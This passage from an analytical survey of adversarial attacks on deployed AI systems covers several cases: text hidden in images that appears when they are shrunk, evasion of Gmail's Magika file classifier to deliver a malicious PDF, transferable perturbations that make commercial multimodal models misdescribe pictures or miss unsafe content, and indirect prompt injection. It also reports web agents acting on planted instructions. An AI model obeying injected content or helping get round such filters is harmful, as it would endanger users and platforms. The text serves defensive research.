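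In 2020, Quiring and colleagues recommended area averaging, which would probably have stopped the attacks Trail of Bits demonstrates. Trail of Bits advises against simply looking for the least vulnerable resizing method, which seems to conflict with that recommendation, but its post discusses attacks on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing and reports no test of area averaging.

### Text that survives averaging

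The later paper *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for caution. The researchers used an image generator to build words into the broad light and dark areas of textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. At 512 × 512 pixels, the fine texture distracts from the words, but shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the words. Area averaging does not help, because it preserves words that are spread over many pixels. In a test on 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with either area averaging or a simple median filter (not the selective one from 2020).

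The attack needs extreme shrinking, however. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when a model did not report the hidden text at full size but did report it in the small version. They tested 300 pictures on four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

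The researchers shrank the pictures themselves, and they do not claim that commercial services reduce pictures to 64 pixels. Models that read the text also rarely acted on it. When the researchers placed the pictures on web pages, two web-browsing assistants took a relevant harmful action in 4.00% and 3.67% of cases, compared with baseline rates of 2.33% and 1.67%.

Their own defence compares the text a model reads in the full-size picture with the text it reads in nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if text consistently appears only in the smaller ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had adapted to it once. It rejected none of 110 harmless pictures, but it has to run a model ten times for every upload. It is weaker and probably more expensive than the 2020 repair because it relies on a model to recognise the text.

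Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, use the model's answers to refine the picture and report much higher success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their evidence is weak. They used 20 pictures and one model, and they give the success rate as 84.5% in the abstract but 87% and 91% in the results. They also report an average of about 12 calls to the model and 23 rounds of refinement per trial, which is inconsistent because their method needs at least one call each round.

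## Gmail's malware scanner: fooling the component that sorts files

An email attachment normally reaches the provider's servers unchanged. A perturbation in a file therefore doesn't have to survive printing, photographing or resizing, but the altered file still has to open on the recipient's computer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) sent a malicious PDF through Gmail after fooling the model that identifies an attachment's file type. They argue that Gmail therefore never gave the file to its specialised PDF scanner.

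### Sorting before scanning

Gmail checks hundreds of billions of files a week. The most thorough malware scanners need too much computing power to run on all of them, as Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues explain in *Magika* (2024). Nasr and colleagues describe three stages:

1. A fast program looks for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware.
2. If it finds none, other programs work out the file's type. One of them is Magika, a small neural network, and others use hand-written rules.
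3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs.

A scanner built for Windows programs is unlikely to flag a harmful script inside a PDF. If the second stage misclassifies the PDF as a Windows program, the malware can get through even if the PDF scanner would always have caught it.

Google added Magika because the older ways of identifying a file are easy to confuse. Anyone can rename a file, and hand-written rules can break over trivial details. In one of Fratantonio and colleagues' examples, the standard Unix tool correctly identifies a line of JavaScript but labels it plain text if there are spaces around the equals sign. According to *Magika* (2024), Google's post announcing the model's release, the better sorting let Gmail and other Google services send 11% more files to specialised document scanners.

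Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is. It takes the first 512, 512 from the middle and the last 512. It gives a probability for each of 113 file types, and if no type is likely enough, it outputs "text" or "unknown". On test files it was right about 99% of the time. The small input keeps it fast, at around six milliseconds per file on one processor, but also lets an attacker ignore the rest of the file.

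### An attack with the production parameters

In February 2024, Google published Magika's code and parameters. Nasr and colleagues sent several files through Gmail, compared its behaviour with the public copy's, and confirmed that Gmail was running a model with the same parameters. They could therefore run a white-box attack on their own computers, without training a substitute model or sending Gmail thousands of queries.

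Seven of the ten researchers had also worked on the Magika paper, which had warned of this risk. It noted that attackers could use the public model to compute small changes to a file, although it might be hard to make those changes and still have a file that opens.

The usual image attacks don't work directly on files. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a byte is a whole number from 0 to 255 and often behaves more like a letter than a brightness level. The letters P and Q have neighbouring values, yet a file that starts with "%QDF" is no longer a valid PDF. No byte value lies between them either, so the attacker can't take a tiny step along the gradient.

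Nasr and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou and colleagues had published in 2023 for attacks on language models. It uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of promising changes:

1. The program computes the gradient for every byte and picks the positions where a change should matter most.
2. It makes many copies of the file. In each copy it replaces one of these bytes with a trial value.
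3. It runs the model on every copy and keeps the one that brings the model closest to a wrong answer.
4. It starts again from that copy, until the model gets the type wrong.

The third step is necessary because the gradient predicts only the effect of very small changes, and going from 20 to 200 is a large one. Here is a made-up search over three bytes in a PDF that the model at first labels correctly with a probability of 0.98:

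| Byte changed | Probability of "PDF" in round 1 | Probability of "PDF" in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.71 | already changed |
| C | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The program keeps the change to B in the first round and adds the change to A in the second. The method is greedy because it takes the best single change each round. Changing A and C together might have worked better, but the program never tries that pair, so it finds a small set of changes that is not always the smallest. Trying more copies per round improved the attack up to about 8,000 copies and helped little after that.

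The main test used 1,130 files, ten of each type, and counted an attack as successful if Magika assigned any wrong type. In a first experiment that ignored whether the files still worked, changing five bytes was enough in 90% of cases. Five bytes is a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes, but about 0.3% of the bytes that Magika reads. Nasr and colleagues consider this similar to the size of perturbation in other adversarial attacks.

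### Changes that leave the file usable

In practice, an attacker can't put those five bytes anywhere in the file. The operating system often uses the first few bytes to decide which program should open a file. That program then relies on other bytes, such as those that give the length of a section or the position of the next one. If the attacker overwrites any of these, the file may produce an error message instead of running the malware.

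Most formats also contain bytes that make no difference to what the program does, such as comments, descriptive names and obsolete fields. Nasr and colleagues call them blind spots. The attacker lists these positions and lets the search change nothing else. Magika's input is the file's own bytes, so the attacker can make the changes directly in the file. This is easier than the Android attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues studied, in which the attacker had to find a working program that produced the features she wanted.

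How many bytes an attacker can control depends on the file format. Some archive formats let an attacker fill the beginning of the file almost freely, and most document and media formats accept extra comments or metadata. Other formats have only a few scattered fields that an attacker can change. Nasr and colleagues estimate that in most common binary formats, an attacker can freely set more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes.

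They tested PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF (Linux program) files. When they preserved the format, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the attack always worked with no limit on the number of changes. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

The 90% figure is less general than it sounds. The test set has ten files of each type, so the seven formats account for only 70 of the 1,130 files. The files were also not known to be malware, although Nasr and colleagues call them malicious in one place. They came from Magika's test data. Fratantonio and colleagues had collected that data from GitHub and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and had discarded every VirusTotal file that any engine flagged.

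Malware is probably just as easy to disguise, since Magika classifies files by type, not by whether they are harmful. But the researchers checked only the files for their Gmail demonstration to confirm that the malicious behaviour survived. In the abstract, they also conflate two results when they write that the 90% success rate "thereby" allowed them to send malware over Gmail. The rate is the share of files that Magika misclassified, and they report sending only one malicious PDF through Gmail.

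### One malicious PDF through Gmail

Nasr and colleagues had permission from the Gmail team and sent the PDF only to a second account of their own. They first had to get past checks that don't involve Magika. Gmail refuses attachments whose names end in ".exe", and it appeared to send any file whose name ends in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. They therefore removed the file's extension.

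They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it, and altered the file to fool the rule-based tools that identify file types. They then changed enough harmless bytes for Magika to stop classifying it as a PDF, and the email arrived.

A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker, because on many computers the victim can't open it with a double click. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, identified the file type from its contents and opened the file in its PDF viewer. On systems that don't do this, the attacker would have to persuade the victim to put the extension back, which might make some people suspicious.

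The larger problem is that the researchers report no control. They state in a caption that Gmail would have detected the file without the adversarial changes, but they give no result for sending the original. Gmail's PDF scanner may well be better than the popular scanners that had missed the file, or it may have missed the file too, in which case the misrouting made no difference. In a convincing test, the researchers would have sent the same PDF with and without the changes, omitting the extension both times, and repeated this with several samples.

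The demonstration shows that a malicious file with these changes can pass every stage of Gmail's scanner, but not how often this would work or how much the changes contributed. Because the researchers started with a sample that was already hard to detect, it gives only limited support to their argument that fooling the sorter spares an attacker the hard work of hiding malware from scanners.

The attack also doesn't show that Magika made Gmail less secure. Before Google added the model, an attacker had to fool only the rule-based tools, which Nasr and colleagues still had to fool. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that several million files a day reach the scanners for Microsoft Office documents only because of Magika. An attacker who fools Magika probably removes that extra protection for her own file, but other people's files still benefit from it.

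### Making the private model different

For the defence, the researchers and Gmail's developers started from the idea that Gmail could run a private model that differs from the public one. The attacker would still know the training method and could collect similar files, but she would have to compute her changes on substitute models and hope that they also worked on Gmail's model. Nasr and colleagues gathered about 20 million files for their own substitutes.

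The researchers first retrained the same network from a different random starting point. With ten changed bytes, an attack computed on one substitute fooled the retrained model 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% when the attacker had the exact parameters. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Even one extra substitute helped noticeably, and with many, the attack came close to the success rate achieved with the exact parameters.

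Changing the network's architecture also made the attack harder for someone who had only the released model. The attacker again responded by training more substitutes, this time varying the number and size of their layers. Success rose with the number and diversity of the substitutes, though Nasr and colleagues note that this method could not guarantee evasion.

The next defence hides which bytes the model reads. Suppose the public model reads bytes 1 to 512 at the beginning of a file and the private one reads bytes 201 to 712. A change to byte 50 then has no effect on the private model. The researchers shifted each of the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes, which greatly reduced the success of an attack from a single substitute.

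However, the number of plausible shifts is limited. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with random shifts could raise her success rate above 90%. She needed fewer substitutes if she first sent test files to the private model and used its classifications to narrow down the shifts. This assumes that she can see those classifications, not just whether an email arrived.

### What adversarial training cost

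Nasr and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which they changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of a file and taught the private model to identify its type correctly anyway. This protected the model only up to about the number of bytes changed in training. An attacker who changed more soon succeeded almost every time.

The training also made the model worse at sorting ordinary files:

| Bytes changed in training | Accuracy on ordinary files | Wrong types per million files |
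|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 97% | 30,000 |
| 15 | below 90% | more than 100,000 |

A difference of two percentage points means 20,000 more errors in every million files, or three times as many as before. For every hundred billion files Gmail handles, that would be another two billion errors. The real number could be higher or lower, because the test set contains every file type equally often and email doesn't. Sending a file to the wrong scanner would usually do no damage, because only a small share of these files would contain malware.

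A model with 97% accuracy would still sort files much better than earlier tools. In Fratantonio and colleagues' comparison, the best older tool had an average F1 score, a related measure that counts both missed and false identifications, of 72% across all 113 file types. Losing two points of accuracy might therefore be acceptable in exchange for real protection. But Gmail would gain very little if an attacker can get around the defence by changing an eleventh or twelfth byte in a comment.

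The experiment is less informative about adversarial training in general, because Nasr and colleagues computed every altered file against the fixed public model. Adversarial training usually computes them against the model being trained, so that the model also learns from weaknesses that appear during training. That version might have held up better, though it would probably have reduced accuracy too. The researchers treated their attempt as a baseline and didn't pursue it, partly because an attacker could train her substitutes in the same way.

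### Pointing the gradients apart

Changes transfer between two models more easily when their gradients point in similar directions. Similarity unpairing, which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin proposed in 2023, trains the public model to have different gradients from the private one. It minimises

$$J\big(f_{\text{pub}}(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \cdot \cos\big(\nabla_x J_{\text{pub}},\, \nabla_x J_{\text{priv}}\big)$$

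Here $y$ is the file's true type, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second is the cosine similarity of the two models' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the gradients (2, −1) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 0, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so a small step along the first gradient has almost no effect on the other model.

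This lowered the public model's accuracy only slightly, and it made attacks computed on that model alone less successful. But an attacker who knew about the defence could make her own unpaired versions of the public model and attack them all together. As she added more versions, the number of bytes she had to change to succeed 90% of the time fell sharply.

### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

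Gmail adopted a defence that uses hidden preprocessing to try to make the two models' gradients differ. The software scrambles a file's 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them, and Google trains the model on scrambled files from the start. The scrambling uses AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Ordinary AES repeats its steps for at least ten rounds, but Gmail's version uses only one.

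The beginning of a standard AES round shows why the key matters. The software combines each byte with a byte of the key and then replaces the result according to a fixed table:

| Original byte | Result if the key byte is 0 | Result if the key byte is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 124 |
| 1 | 124 | 99 |

Changing the byte from 0 to 1 has opposite effects under the two keys, so a substitute trained with the wrong key learns from different numbers. A full round then mixes bytes in groups of four, so one changed byte alters four of the bytes the model receives. The details in Gmail may differ because Nasr and colleagues use a modified form of AES.

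More rounds would hide more from the attacker but leave the model less to learn from. After one round, some regular patterns remain because the same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block, and the network can still learn to recognise a PDF from them. Accuracy fell only a little with one round but dropped significantly with more. A common variant of AES that makes each block depend on the one before it also reduced accuracy too much. With one round, the scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

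Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who had trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The attacker succeeded 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

That attacker needs a lot of computing time. Fratantonio and colleagues took almost seven days to train the original Magika on one graphics card, so training 512 such models would take nearly ten years on one card, or a week on 512 cards. The attacker could probably train each model for much less time, since Magika's accuracy was already very high after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data.

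The 50 bytes are a weaker barrier than they appear. Nasr and colleagues caution that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Larger changes to an image are easier to see, but nobody looks at the bytes in a file's comments, and many formats have room for a thousand of them. The defended model can also fail when an attacker changes many bytes at random. The result is good evidence that the public model no longer gives an attacker much help in choosing which bytes to change, but it doesn't show that a file's type has become hard to disguise.

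### What the key does not protect

The defence depends on the key and the private parameters staying secret. An intruder or employee who obtained both could run the original white-box attack again, with the scrambling step included. One round of AES is also not secure encryption, so someone who could see both the original and scrambled bytes could easily recover the key. But an outsider who sends email to Gmail sees only what happens to the message.

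An attacker can send altered files to her own account, see which ones arrive, and use the results to guide a query attack without knowing the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the private model directly works better than transferring changes from substitutes, but they don't report by how much. This gap matters because a determined attacker who found that transfer no longer worked would presumably try queries next.

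Gmail's responses tell an attacker little, though, because they reflect the whole pipeline. If a message doesn't arrive, she can't tell whether Magika, a rule or a malware scanner stopped it. Each attempt with real malware may also count against her account. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that security systems of this kind log what users send and can slow down or cut off suspicious users. Nobody has published a measurement of how many attempts an attack on Gmail would take.

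Keyed defences for image classifiers are older, and their record is mixed. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that withstood several adaptive attacks in the paper's own tests, including one that averaged across 30 guessed keys. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier key-based approach.

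Some researchers have responded by using several keys. The system in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023) chooses at random among four models with different keys. A white-box attack failed when the attacker knew at most one key. The random choice also improved resistance to a query attack, which a single key may not stop.

No attack on Gmail's version appears to have been published by October 2026. This is only weak evidence of its strength, because outsiders can't easily test it. The researchers withheld their attack code so that criminals could not use it, they can't share Google's training data, and experiments with malware on the live service would need Google's permission. The researchers released code for the defence, so others could build a similar system and attack it.

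The scrambling also protects only those who train a private model. Software that uses the public Magika to enforce security rules still runs parameters that anyone can download. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month. Nasr and colleagues did not test their attack on version 1.0, which recognises over 200 file types, but an attacker would again have everything she needs to compute the gradient.

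## Commercial multimodal models: image perturbations that transfer

GPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Their developers keep the parameters private, so an attacker can't download a copy as she could with Magika. But she can download image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, as FaceNet does with faces. Several research groups have used these encoders to compute small changes to a picture that make commercial models describe a different scene.

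### Why open encoders are useful substitutes

In most multimodal models, an image encoder converts the image into numbers and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. If a perturbation changes the numbers for an image of a camera into numbers typical of a street, the language model will describe a street.

CLIP, a public encoder from OpenAI, was trained on captioned pictures to represent each picture with numbers similar to those for its caption, so the numbers reflect what the picture shows. Many open multimodal models use CLIP or a similar encoder. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the closed models use, but an attack can transfer to them if their encoders represent pictures much as CLIP does.

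Nie and colleagues measured this kind of similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two encoders arrange the same pictures:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \; \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$X$ holds one encoder's numbers and $Y$ the other's, with a row for each picture and every column shifted to an average of zero. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three encoders each give a single number to three pictures:

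| Encoder | Dog | Wolf | Bus | CKA with encoder A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Encoders A and B produce different numbers, but both place the dog and the wolf close together and the bus far away. Encoder C separates the dog from the wolf.

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare two CLIP encoders with the encoders inside two open multimodal models. An encoder works in a series of steps called layers, and the closest match was not always between the final layers. They couldn't repeat this on closed models, because the comparison needs the encoder's internal numbers. For those models, the main evidence of similarity is that the attacks work.

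### The common method

The attacker starts with a source picture, such as one of a camera, and a target picture showing what she wants the model to describe, such as a busy street.

1. She takes a random crop of each picture and enlarges it to the size the encoders need.
2. She runs both crops through several open encoders and measures how similar the two lists are.
3. She computes the gradient and changes the source picture slightly to make the lists more similar.
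4. If any pixel has moved more than the limit allows, she moves it back to the limit.
5. After about 300 rounds, she sends the finished picture to the commercial model.

As a formula, the task is

$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_m \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\Big[1 - \cos\big(f_m(a(x+r)),\; f_m(b(v))\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the source picture, $v$ the target picture, $f_m$ one of the encoders, $a$ and $b$ random crops, and $\epsilon$ the pixel limit, usually 16/255. If an encoder gives the camera the list (1, 0) and the street (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. An altered camera picture with the list (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.8 to the street and only 0.6 to the original camera, although a person still sees a camera.

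M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, has random cropping as its main contribution. Because the crops keep changing, the perturbation has to reproduce details from many parts of the target, not just its overall character. The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

FOA-Attack, from the same year, also compares parts of the pictures directly. It groups similar patches in each picture and pairs the groups to minimize the total mismatch. If the source contains sky and a bird, and the target contains a lake and an elephant, it might pair the sky with the lake and the bird with the elephant.

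Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) introduced FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The attack weakens the fine-grained part of the gradient, which they believe mostly reflects peculiarities of the open encoders, and keeps the broader patterns.

The earlier attacks compare only the encoders' final outputs. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, compares several late layers and also uses captions of both pictures. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders so that the perturbation can't depend on any one part. It also penalises similarities that are uneven across encoders. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 on two encoders have the same average as 0.6 and 0.6, but O-Attack scores the second pair higher because a perturbation that works on both encoders is more likely to work on a third.

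Two studies from October 2026 change other parts of the method. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extend FOA-Attack by varying the picture's brightness and colour balance during the calculation and putting less weight on groups of patches that have no good counterpart. They test it on six closed and six open models, and on five further commercial ones. They prove that pairing the groups helps an attack transfer, but the proof assumes that improving the right pairs on an open encoder also moves the closed model towards the target, which an attacker can't check in advance.

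In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) observe that encoders often focus on different parts of a picture. They cover one area at a time, query a multimodal model about what the picture shows, and concentrate the perturbation where covering the picture changes the answers most. The attacker can query either the target model or an open model in its place. They report success rates of up to 97% with queries to the target and up to 93% without them, on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures are best cases, so they don't show how much querying the target usually helps.

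### Results on ten commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested seven attacks on 1,000 pairs of photographs. They counted an attempt as successful if a judging model gave a similarity score above 0.5 to two descriptions written by the same model, one of the altered picture and one of the target.

| Attack | Average over ten models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 29.1% | 42.8% |
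| FOA-Attack | 44.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 43.5% | 76.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% | 46.5% | 76.4% |
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

The paper mainly compares O-Attack with M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which use the same three CLIP encoders. This isolates the method fairly but makes the advance look larger than it is, because M-Attack-V2, a later version of M-Attack that uses a fourth encoder, had already reached 65.5%. O-Attack's advantage over M-Attack-V2 is also much smaller on Claude than on GPT-5.4. At least one of the ten models tested is not its maker's strongest, since "Gemini 3.1" is the small Flash-Lite version.

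O-Attack takes only about four minutes per picture on one consumer graphics card. A reduced version takes about a minute and a half and still succeeded 71.7% of the time on six of the models. With a single encoder, O-Attack still averaged a 60.0% success rate on those six. FRA-Attack depends more on having several encoders. With only one, its success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6.

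The pixel limit has a large effect. These are average success rates at the 0.5 threshold:

| Largest change to a pixel | O-Attack, six models | FRA-Attack, three models |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | not tested | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | not tested | 80.0% |

Nie and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they measured the size of the changes rather than asking people whether they could see them. In the paper's examples, one attacked model described an altered picture as distorted and glitched, and another described a duck laid over a toy-like structure. The enlarged perturbations also show outlines of the target scene, so a careful viewer might notice a faint second picture.

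More reasoning before the answer did not reliably protect models. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without a reasoning mode. With it, FRA-Attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation has already corrupted the visual information when reasoning begins. Nie and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 64% to 70% on GPT-5.5 and conclude that reasoning can make the attack stronger. A six-point rise on one model is weak evidence for that, but neither study supports relying on reasoning as a defence.

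### When a description counts as a success

All these figures depend on the judging model's score and on the threshold of 0.5. The judge compares two descriptions and returns a number from 0 to 1. Its instructions tell it to ignore fine details and give a rough scale:

- 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme but a different description.
- 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject, seen differently or with details missing.
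- 0.7 to 0.8 means the same core meaning.
- 1.0 means nearly identical.

A score just above 0.5 can therefore mean that an attack only partly succeeded. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The sheep come from the target, but the boat comes from the source and the truck from neither.

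Yuan and colleagues published FRA-Attack's results at four thresholds, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

The same attack on Claude looks almost certain to work at a threshold of 0.3 and likely to fail at 0.9. Across all the closed models in the study, including those with reasoning switched on, the success rate at 0.9 was between 3.3% and 15.0%. O-Attack's success rate also falls as the threshold gets stricter, and approaches zero on many models at the strictest thresholds.

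A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict for most purposes, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can differ in wording and in which details they mention. A simple control would be to have the model describe the unaltered target image twice and score the two descriptions against each other. If they often scored below 0.9, the attack could hardly be expected to do better. Neither paper reports such a control.

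Yuan and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use similarity scores. They extracted up to three main nouns from the description of the target and looked for them in the description of the altered picture. On GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, at least one noun appeared in 73–92% of cases, but all of them appeared in only 20–28%. These results suggest that the attack often brings the target's subject into the description but seldom gives the attacker control over everything the model writes.

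The scores can also be too high. In Yuan and colleagues' study, four older attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time at the 0.5 threshold on every model except the open model Gemma 3 27B, where they reached 9–16%. At 0.9, one of them scored 10.0% on Gemma, slightly more than FRA-Attack's 9.5%. Attacks that fail on every other model are unlikely to have made Gemma describe the target almost perfectly, so something about Gemma's descriptions or the judge probably produced high scores without a successful attack. The closed models show no sign of this problem, since the older attacks scored 0% on all of them at 0.9.

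The choice of threshold matters less for comparing attacks, because their ranking is nearly the same at all four thresholds. Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't change at all, but M-Attack-V2 overtakes FRA-Attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.7 and 0.9. Comparing success rates between papers is riskier. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 46.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test but 37.9% in Yuan and colleagues', partly because Yuan and colleagues switched off a feature that collects extra pictures similar to the target.

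### Who is harmed

Altering a picture to fool a model is useful to an attacker when the model's answer affects somebody else and people still need to see the picture's original content, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match. An attacker who uploads an altered picture to her own chat only gets a wrong description of a picture she already has, which harms nobody else.

Content moderation meets both conditions. Nie and colleagues gave two models unsafe pictures from a public collection and asked whether each contained a particular kind of unsafe content. The figures are averages over illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content:

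| Model | Unsafe pictures detected, unaltered | Detected after O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

This result doesn't depend on the similarity threshold. The attack succeeds if the model calls an unsafe picture safe, whether or not it describes the target correctly. In one example, a model described a violent picture as a decorated kitchen. The result is the strongest evidence of practical harm in these studies, but the researchers asked general-purpose models a moderation question and didn't test an actual platform's moderation system. Even without an attack, one model missed about a quarter of the unsafe pictures and the other about a third, so a platform that relied on these models alone would already have had a serious problem.

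In the other important case, the picture comes from a third party. A shopper might ask an assistant about a seller's photograph, or a blind person might ask it to describe a picture in a news post. The user did not alter the picture and may not be able to check the answer. If the assistant can also take actions based on the picture, the damage may go beyond a wrong description.

Nie and colleagues measured something close to this by asking six models about the original content of altered pictures. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 50.3% to 12.1%. That drop would be enough for an attacker who only wants to make the assistant useless on her picture.

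A dishonest seller would usually want a more specific error, such as the assistant identifying a cheap bag as an expensive brand. The main tests provide little evidence about such errors, because they pair unrelated photographs at random and replace the whole scene, and the judge ignores small details. Changing one bag into another might be easier, because the two pictures are already similar, or harder, because the difference lies in details that the perturbation doesn't reproduce accurately.

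### Programming interfaces, websites and filters

Nie and colleagues reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' programming interfaces. Yuan and colleagues used the companies' own interfaces. Neither group tested the chat websites and apps that most people use. A website may resize or compress an upload before the model receives it, add its own instructions to the user's question, or run a separate safety check. Any of these could weaken the attack, but results from programming interfaces don't show by how much. Nie and colleagues warn against applying a result from one version or interface to another.

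Some of these steps are easy to imitate. Yuan and colleagues applied three simple filters to FRA-Attack's pictures before sending them to the models. Each figure is the success rate at the 0.5 threshold on 100 pairs, and the first row comes from a separate test in the same paper:

| Filter | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
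| Cropping to the central 90% and enlarging | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

Compression made almost no difference to the attack. Cropping may even have helped it, which is plausible because the attacker computes the perturbation over random crops. A website's ordinary image processing would therefore not necessarily stop the attack.

Blurring was much more effective, although the blur was mild. Each pixel kept about 62% of its own value and took the rest from its neighbours. If a perturbation raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 16 in a checkerboard pattern, this blur shrinks the changes to about 5, while a broad patch that is 16 brighter stays almost the same. The blur's effectiveness suggests that FRA-Attack still depends heavily on fine detail, even though it favours broad patterns.

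Before relying on blur, an operator would need to know how it affects descriptions of ordinary pictures, where small text might become harder to read, and whether it works against attackers who expect it. Yuan and colleagues don't report the first, and they computed their perturbations without allowing for the blur. An attacker who expected it could blur the picture in every round of the calculation, just as Jia and colleagues already vary its brightness and colour.

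## Assistants and agents: content written by strangers

In the earlier cases, the attacker had to deliver her altered input to the model by holding it up to a camera, uploading it or attaching it to an email. When a company connects a language model to a mailbox or a search engine, she only has to send a message or publish a page. The software fetches it and adds it to the model's input, alongside a question from a user she may never have met. She changes nothing inside the product, so its system integrity is intact. Eykholt and colleagues asked how an outsider would get access, but that question hardly arises here because these products are designed to read text from outsiders.

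### Instructions in place of perturbations

Hidden text in a resized picture is one way to deliver an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to distinguish this attack from direct prompt injection, in which users type text into their own chat that overrides the developer's instructions. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved page as one piece of text, and nothing reliably separates the parts it should follow from the parts it should only read.

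A planted instruction is an adversarial example under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition but not under the usual mathematical one, because the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input or compute a gradient. The attacker writes ordinary sentences, which, as Greshake and colleagues point out, takes less skill and money than earlier attacks and almost no knowledge of the model. Training a model to ignore small perturbations doesn't help, because the language model reads the text correctly and then follows it, whereas an image classifier under attack misidentifies its input, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat.

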